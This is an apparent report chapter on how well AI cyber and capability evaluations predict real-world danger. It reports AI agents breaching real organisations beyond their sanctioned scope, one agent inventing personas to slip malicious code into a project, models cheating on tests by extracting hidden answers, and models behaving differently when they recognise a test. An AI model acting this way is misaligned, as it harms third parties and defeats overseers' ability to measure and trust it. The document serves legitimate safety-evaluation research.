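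Before the intrusion, OpenAI reported in GPT-5.6's system card that Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but had been unable to carry out complete attacks on "hardened" (well-secured) targets without human help. Afterwards, OpenAI wrote that agents could work together to "successfully attack hardened production environments".

The two statements are compatible because the first is about Sol and the second is about a large group of agents led by a different model. Sol's part in the intrusion was fairly small. One Sol agent repeated a break-in that another agent had already worked out, and Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get wider access. Other Sol agents read or copied small amounts of protected data. Given the system card, this is roughly what one would expect from a model that can do parts of an attack but not the whole.

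Irregular, an outside company that tests models for developers, had reached a similar view of Sol. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set, with clear limitations against hardened targets. But Irregular also found that Sol could discover and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. A reader who took from the system card only that Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets would have underestimated what it could do to real software.

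The research model has no such verdict to compare with the event. OpenAI did not intend to release it, and the GPT-5.6 system card covers other models. ExploitGym was one of the tests meant to measure the research model's ability, so the attack happened during the evaluation that should have revealed the risk beforehand. METR also found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Even an accurate score for a single agent would not have measured what they could do together.

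"Hardened" is too vague a term to determine whether the verdict on Sol was right. Hugging Face's systems blocked some attempts but not others. To check such a verdict against a real incident, evaluators would have to say which defences stopped the model in the test, and investigators would have to establish whether the real target had the same defences.

### Breaches that needed little skill

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

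Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage. In four runs, it obtained credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then got further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased test model compromised an application belonging to a third organisation. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

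Mythos 5's system card described it as the most capable model Anthropic had evaluated on cyber tasks, so its success against a real company is no surprise. According to Epoch AI, it completed 36.7% of its runs in the long attack scenarios that Irregular also used for Sol, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. But these breaches did not require a model that capable. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws. Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three, and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had completed only half of AISI's range on average.

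A model can therefore break into a real company without being able to finish a simulated attack on one. AISI is right that its ranges are easier than most well-run networks, but an attacker who doesn't care which company it gets into can look for the weakest. Anthropic's test model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one. If one system in 10,000 had a weakness that a model could exploit, a search of 9,000 would find at least one such system 59% of the time. A range with a single fixed target measures how the model would do against that target, so it can overstate the danger to a bank and understate the danger to the worst-protected companies.

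The three models also behaved differently when there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, but then decided that it was in a simulation after all. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. They still show why harm is a poor measure of ability, because the newest model would have breached nothing if it had stopped earlier, yet it would have been just as capable of a breach.

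### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

AISI had a similar problem in late July, although it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they had the same resources as a human attacker. It was comparing two ranges by testing seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

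In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the most serious attempts all failed. These failures are some of the best evidence of what undefended ranges leave out, because a suspicious person doing ordinary review stopped an agent that no technical barrier had stopped. AISI adds that several attempts failed narrowly and that a more capable agent might have succeeded.

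Faults in the test contributed here too. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its permitted scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way, and it cannot yet say how far they understood that they were contacting real people.

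### Why the incidents do not give a rate

AISI's figures come closest to giving a rate of unsanctioned action. They imply that Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. But the runs were not independent, because agents left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. The percentages also include failed attempts, so they measure what the models were inclined to do under these conditions more than what they could accomplish.

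Anthropic's review found a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's test is almost 5,000 times as high. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two organisations set up their tests and what they counted. Anthropic counted successful breaches, and its total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it looked for a target there. A capability test is supposed to help estimate the probability that a model would break into a company if an attacker told it to, and neither figure is that probability.

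In OpenAI's later experiments, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside the task when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. The result is preliminary, and it concerns how likely the models are to do this rather than whether they can. An attacker who got hold of the models could remove the instructions and use their full ability.

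The GPT-5.6 system card did contain a warning about propensity. In separate tests of coding work, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. This finding was more relevant than the verdict on hardened targets to an accident in which agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. But it did not indicate how large such an accident could be, and readers would hardly have expected an intrusion by 700 agents.

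A list of known incidents also doesn't show how many have occurred. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. Other developers may have cases in their records that they haven't looked for, and nobody has counted the times a model could have done something similar but did not.

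The absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. It found that this comparison partly relied on an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that some of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. Even if the models had been equal, a few months without known incidents could mean that they were harmless, that safeguards worked, that no capable attacker had tried, or that victims had not noticed, as two of the three victims in Anthropic's case had not.

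So the evidence that cyber tests predict what models do on real systems is suggestive at best. The models behind most of the known incidents had high cyber scores, but developers and AISI were also testing those models intensively that summer, with their safeguards reduced. Weaker models might have breached some of the same poorly protected systems given the same opportunities. To find out whether scores predict success, researchers would need to have strong and weak models attack the same real systems, with the owners' permission, and record every success and failure. Companies already pay people to attack their networks in this way. AISI intends to track how AI performs in such work, which could provide the first results with a known number of attempts and known defences.

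## Do precursor capabilities give warning in time?

Some safeguards take months or years to build, so a developer who learns that a model is dangerous only after training it has little time to prepare. Developers therefore also test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. When a precursor appears, they start building safeguards, or hold back the next model until they are ready. For example, a model that can exploit one flaw in a practice system may do little harm, but its developer might take that ability as a sign that a later model will be able to break into whole networks.

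Barnett and Thiergart describe the procedure in five steps. Evaluators work out how a future model could cause harm, choose precursor abilities that should appear before the harmful ones, design proxy tasks for these precursors, and try to get current models to do the tasks. If a model succeeds, the developer stops development or release until it has taken sufficient precautions. This procedure requires one more inference than an ordinary proxy task. Evaluators infer from success on the proxy task that the model has the precursor, and then infer from the precursor that the danger is near but has not yet arrived.

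### Assumptions about models that don't exist yet

To forecast the capabilities of future models, evaluators need complete threat modelling, valid proxies and adequate elicitation, as they do when evaluating existing models. Barnett and Thiergart add four assumptions that matter only for forecasts.

One assumption is that no model can gain the dangerous ability without first having the precursor. This is plausible in some cases. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify the assumption yet, because researchers understand too little about how abilities arise in training. If a model can gain the dangerous ability without the precursor, its developer may get no warning from testing for the precursor.

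A precursor may be necessary for a harm and still appear too late to give warning. If a harm requires four abilities and models already have three, they become dangerous as soon as they gain the fourth. Barnett and Thiergart therefore also require a large enough gap between the precursor and the danger, measured in compute (the amount of calculation used in training). They say there is no method for predicting the size of this gap, or even whether it exists.

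A precursor capability and the dangerous one may also appear together because they have the same cause. Suppose that finding a flaw in software and turning it into an attack both depend on keeping track of a very large program. A training run that improved this skill enough would produce both abilities at once. Finding flaws would then be an excellent indicator of danger but give no advance warning of it. Evaluators who saw that the two abilities always occurred together in past models might still mistake finding flaws for an excellent precursor.

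The other two assumptions are that evaluators can track everything that makes models more capable, including compute, design, data and training methods, and that they can use this information to make accurate predictions. A good track record would give people some confidence in such predictions, but Barnett and Thiergart found none in 2024, and they warn that there may be few generations of models left to build one. Anthropic's forecast for small replicating models could become part of a track record, since it has a date and anyone can check it.

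### Margins, alert levels and testing intervals

Developers try to get early warning by testing often and by setting alert thresholds below the capability level they fear. Google DeepMind (2024) defined Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. It planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one of these levels. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an updated post (Google DeepMind, 2025).

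Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a numerical margin. Anthropic described the policy that year as a set of if-then rules under which it would not release a model that showed certain dangerous capabilities, or train more powerful ones, until safeguards were in place. It acknowledged that its higher levels described systems nobody had yet built, unlike the biosafety levels it had used as a model, which include existing pathogens.

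The margin between the warning level and the danger was a factor of six in "effective compute", which combines the compute used in training with gains in efficiency. Three times the compute, used three times as efficiently, counts as a ninefold increase. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase. If a model crossed the warning level just after one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of only 1.5 before the danger. Anthropic also retested every three months to catch improvements made after training.

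In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had kept its teams from developing better tests. It also dropped the sixfold margin, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a margin should be. It instead required informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's results. Anthropic was candid about its uncertainty, but that uncertainty could equally justify a generous fixed margin.

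The same revision shows that developers can set a warning level too low. Under the 2023 policy, a model able to replicate autonomously would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic later decided that the levels of this ability it had first considered did not require them. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. This is a sensible use of a precursor, because a false alarm then leads to some extra work instead of a delayed model.

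Anthropic's 2026 policy has no fixed margin and no preset tests. The July version requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company makes a case about how much risk its models pose and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

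These deadlines keep the public informed, but they don't guarantee a warning before the danger arises, because the 30 days begin only when staff have decided that a model already in use could pose the greater risk. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. These would be closer to a precursor test.

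### Tripwires and the hardest tests

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a method for choosing tripwires, which are capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a model has one, its developer must have particular safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and had a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult to build, because a developer can introduce cheap, quick ones as soon as the risk seems plausible, without a tripwire.

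He suggests six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state to develop far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- greatly improving such a state's ability to carry out cyber operations;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective;
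- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up.

Most of these tripwire capabilities are themselves dangerous, so a developer who waits for one to appear gets no warning. The warning has to come from easier tests. Karnofsky starts with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. For cyber operations, experts would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. Evaluators then design cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass.

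A model that fails the tests that are easy to run is probably some way from the tripwire. Once models start passing those tests, the developer needs the limit eval, which may take too long. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is fairly close to Karnofsky's first example, and a developer would have to start preparing such a trial well before models began passing the easier-to-run tests. If a model passed the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, because no harder practical test would remain.

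Some of his tripwires also warn of other dangers. He expects AI that can automate AI research to be an early sign of AI that can do research in other fields. Highly cost-effective persuasion might warn of a model that could manipulate a company's staff into removing its safeguards. These warnings depend on the abilities appearing in the expected order, an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart question.

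### How much notice a test can give

A calculation with invented figures shows what determines the length of a warning. Suppose that a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measures how close it is to some danger. The danger lies at four times the warning level, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguards take six months to build. The horizon has to double twice between the warning level and the danger. In the worst case, a model crosses the warning level just after a test and the developer finds out three months later, so:

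notice = (2 × doubling time) − 3 months

| Doubling time | From warning level to danger | Notice in the worst case | Compared with the six months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | 5 months to spare |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 1 month short |
| 89 days | About 6 months | About 3 months | About 3 months short |

METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of about four months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

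In this example, the developer has enough notice only if the horizon takes at least four and a half months to double. More frequent testing would be enough at a doubling time of four months, but not quite at 89 days. Two doublings would take 178 days, so even a developer who noticed the crossing on the same day would finish the safeguards a few days late. The developer could instead lower the warning level, which at 89 days would have to be about one-eighth of the danger level rather than one-quarter. But more harmless models would then trigger the warning, and a developer who repeatedly had to respond to false alarms might start to ignore them.

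The formula also assumes that ability grows smoothly, but developers release models one at a time. If a new model had five times the horizon of the last, the old one could be below the warning level and the new one already above the dangerous level. Testing during training would make a missed warning less likely, provided evaluators could draw out the full ability of an unfinished model.

The example's most doubtful assumption is that time horizon tracks danger. Time horizon is an attractive general precursor because many harmful activities take a long time and evaluators can plot its trend across models. But AISI calls such horizons "inexact predictors of performance", since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. If a model lacks one skill that an attack requires, the attack may remain impossible even after the model's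 horizon grows fourfold. In biology, a longer horizon on computer tasks does not provide a laboratory or the manual skill to work in one.

The level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on the attacker and the target. A horizon measured at an 80% success rate is of little use to a company facing an attacker who will accept one success in ten attempts. A badly protected company is in danger at a lower level of ability than a bank is. The measured horizon can also change with how evaluators count runs in which a model cheated.

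### The record in cyber

AISI applies the same measure to hacking. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts completing over a third of them and uses experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

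Anyone planning safeguards in November would have had the wrong doubling time. In the invented example, a doubling time of eight months gives 13 months' notice, and one of 4.7 months gives 6.4 months. The expected notice halved in three months, even before the two new models arrived, leaving barely enough time to build the safeguards.

AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The measurements of the newest models are much less certain, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both did so with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which is low by AISI's standards. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI could therefore tell that the models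 had gone past the old trend, but not by how much.

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview and concluded from the improvement between them that a notable jump in ability doesn't always require a new release. A developer who tests only before launch could miss such a change.

OpenAI's ratings are another measure of how quickly cyber ability has advanced. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company launched that it treated as High, which it described as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra Critical. If High serves as a warning of Critical, seven months would be just enough time to prepare safeguards that take six, provided OpenAI began work at once.

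These dates show when OpenAI made its decisions, and the models may have gained the abilities at other times. The February rating was precautionary, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have fully reached High, which would make the gap shorter. Astra must also have had its abilities before OpenAI finished evaluating them, which shortens the gap too. But an earlier model may have reached High without OpenAI recognising it, which would make the gap longer.

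The warning seems to have come early enough for OpenAI to control access to its most capable cyber model, since it released GPT-6 Cyber in November only to vetted customers. The warning did not prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face in July, between the two ratings. By then, OpenAI had known for five months that its models might be High, but its test environment still failed to contain them. The intrusion doesn't prove that any model had reached Critical by July.

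Other organisations had less time. In May, AISI urged them to invest in strong security and called the period a "critical window to build resilience". The intrusion into Hugging Face came about two months later. That is enough time to fix known flaws, but few companies could rebuild their defences that quickly.

### Why an early warning may not lead to action

A warning can also come early enough and still persuade no one. Karnofsky helped devise the first policies of this kind in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action.

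Karnofsky's example is the precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4. More than nine months after Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects models to remain in it for a long time. He thinks a company that paused on its own during this period would probably seem to be crying wolf.

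The old policy also put pressure on the people interpreting the tests. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have required Anthropic to pause, at great cost to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He led the change, so he has a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults, but the pressure he describes is a serious problem for any precursor test whose result can require an expensive response. Evaluators would feel it most when the evidence was ambiguous, which is when an early warning is most useful.

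The old policy worked better when the safeguards it required were achievable. Karnofsky credits it with much of Anthropic's progress in stopping users from bypassing its protections against weapons requests, because researchers prioritised this work largely to meet the policy's standard. At the next level, Anthropic would have had to protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves. Its leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections that quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For safeguards like these, even the 11 months in the most favourable row of the table would be too short.

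A developer willing to pause needs much less warning, because it can build safeguards during the pause. GovAI explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, Anthropic may have to finish its safeguards while development continues, so it depends more on early warnings than it did when it had a fixed margin.

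## How much does a score depend on the test set-up?

A warning level is useful only if the score a developer compares with it is roughly right. But the same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on the software around it, how evaluators count cheating, and whether it behaves differently because it recognises a test. Weak elicitation, such as poor supporting software, lowers a score. Cheating raises it unless evaluators count cheating as failure, which may underrate the model. Recognising a test can raise or lower the score.

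### One model on two harnesses

The clearest public example of a score depending on the set-up comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games unrelated to danger. The player has to discover each game's rules by playing. The score compares a model's performance, in particular how many actions it needs, with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for Astra of 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, both published on the same day in September 2026.

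The Standard harness is deliberately plain and works the same way for every company's models. Between actions, a model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions and summarises the history when it gets too long. The two headline figures are each harness's best result and come from different reasoning settings, but the gap was almost as wide when both used the maximum setting, with Astra scoring 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% on the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, and that run cost less than the Standard run at the maximum setting.

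OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm that changing the harness can have a very large effect.

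ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness, which it uses to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter, which it uses to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. For a danger test, the adapter result usually matters more, because an attacker will use whatever works best. If these had been hacking tasks with a warning level of 80%, Astra would have scored well below that level on one harness and far above it on the other.

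Comparisons between models still need a common harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the improvement was large but much smaller than the coverage suggested.

### How much ability evaluators miss

Before most of today's tests existed, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. For each technique, the paper estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. One small model, trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks,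 although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute.

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Still, a fivefold gain in a dangerous skill would have used up most of the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy without anyone training a new model. Davidson and colleagues suggested a similar margin as a safety buffer.

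Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so the 2023 multipliers don't carry over to current models. A more recent approach is to let models work for much longer. In an experiment reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers and their colleagues raised the token budget far above the usual level and let models submit answers repeatedly. Going from one million tokens to ten million raised scores on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the sample had only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. Exceeding the usual budget raised scores on a set of expert-knowledge questions by 11.9 points. Two software-engineering tests and a medical one gained between 0.3 and 1.3 points.

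The cyber results are the most relevant to danger. On 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, which is 20 times the limit AISI used for its cyber time horizons. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The researchers counted a model as improving if its score rose by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the remaining gains may be small. But a score that is still rising doesn't show a model's maximum ability.

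Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets because they solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate each new model by more than it underestimated the last one, making progress look slower than it is. This is a particular problem for the early warnings in the previous section, which depend on the trend.

Generous conditions can also raise a score above what an attacker would achieve. In half of the main experiment, the models were told after each submission whether it was correct. On the expert questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An attacker who tests an exploit in private gets similar feedback, but a novice growing cells may not find out for days that a step went wrong and may never learn which one. The researchers also gave full credit if any submission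 in a run was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

A more specialised harness doesn't always help. In February METR (2026) compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither product gave a longer time horizon for the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites earlier METR work in which changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes of model version. Both findings would make sense if most of the gain came from giving a bare model tools and a workable memory, and little from refining a harness that already has them, but this is only a guess. Evaluators have no standard correction to add to a low score.

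Changes to a test can also alter the apparent rate of progress. In January METR (2026) introduced new tasks and new software for running them. The estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. If a danger lies two doublings beyond the warning level, this revision shortens the expected notice by 68 days. METR changed the tasks and the software together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

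### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on METR's software tasks, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

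METR calculated the horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The rule for counting cheating can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It cheats in four runs, and of the other six, it solves the task in three and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, which suggests a horizon shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon looks longer than 20 hours. If the evaluators discard the four runs with cheating, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about 20 hours. METR estimates the horizon from many tasks at once,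 but the choice of rule has the same effect.

None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it didn't do, so 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, is probably much too high. It is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

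Discarding the runs would be fair only if cheating had nothing to do with how hard a task was or whether Sol could have solved it. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced different figures for the same model. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

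In a hacking test, cheating may be evidence of the ability that evaluators want to measure. A model that breaks into the scoring program has exploited a software flaw, even if it isn't the one the evaluators planted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to understand ExploitGym's scorer, and a count of honestly solved ExploitGym tasks would have missed the attack, which was the most alarming thing they did. Evaluators can give a model that cheats no credit for the original task and still record what it had to do to cheat.

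### When a model recognises a test

Sometimes a model cheats because it has worked out that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Recognizing the test raised its score, so the score partly measured how well the model could find the key.

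Vishwarupe and colleagues also collect figures from Anthropic's reports. Anthropic examined models' internal representations and found signs that the models recognised they were being tested on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. In an alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests substantially more often than they say so. This is plausible, but the 9% comes from a different test, which may explain some of the gap.

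Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and Anthropic did not measure behaviour alongside these internal signs. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour. They trained a model to take fewer covert actions, then altered its reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed its thoughts about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such thoughts. At least part of its good behaviour therefore depended on believing it was in a test.

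If a model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently as a result, a finding about its propensities may be accurate for the test but wrong for ordinary use. Recognition threatens findings about capability less directly, because success at a task is hard to fake. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, whether or not it knew that nobody would use the exploit.

Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly distinguish between the claims that people base on tests. A claim that a model can do something under the tested conditions still holds if the model recognises the test. A claim about how often it does so in ordinary use becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If being tested reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. More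 runs of the same test would not reveal this, because they would only measure the 5% more precisely.

The error can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may do something harmful in a test when it treats the setting as a simulation without consequences. But the same behavior is dangerous if the setting is real. Claude Mythos 5, for example, treated a real company's systems as part of an exercise.

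A model that recognizes it is being tested can score below its ability by refusing the task, making less effort or deliberately underperforming. This casts much more doubt on failures than on successes, so it especially weakens arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed a test.

Models are already fairly good at telling evaluations from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families.

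Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The scores also depend on the set-up. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those of Claude models as more like real use, and the judges' ranking could change depending on whose transcripts were included. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked poorly for another.

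Other researchers have looked for signs that a model recognizes a test without asking the model directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models examined had internal patterns that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model's answer to a direct question, its internal patterns and its spontaneous remarks may give different indications of awareness, and none of them alone shows how much that awareness changed a test result.

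### What evaluators can report

Readers can judge the effect of elicitation if evaluators publish scores at several budgets instead of one. The AISI researchers recommend this, along with comparing successive models over the same range of budgets. If scores are still rising at the highest budget, the model can probably do more than the test showed. Evaluators would also have to report the number of attempts, the harness, and the feedback the model received.

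*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI used for cyber attacks, argues that developers should publish a capability result as a lower bound and state the conditions under which they elicited it. Reading a result as a lower bound is sensible in most cases, but not when cheating has inflated it, as with the 270 hours for Sol.

Readers also need to know what resources the evaluators assumed attackers would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% for justifying its elicitation methods. The framework named several techniques and tied elicitation effort to attackers' resources. It lost marks because it did not specify those resources, and the reviewers suggested adding details such as the compute used for further training. Without such details, an outsider can't tell whether an attacker with a larger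 budget could get more out of the model.

METR's treatment of Sol is a good example of how to report cheating. METR defined cheating, described cases, gave the result under each rule for scoring it, and said that it trusted none of the results. If evaluators also reported how many runs involved cheating at each task length, readers could see which tasks made the results differ.

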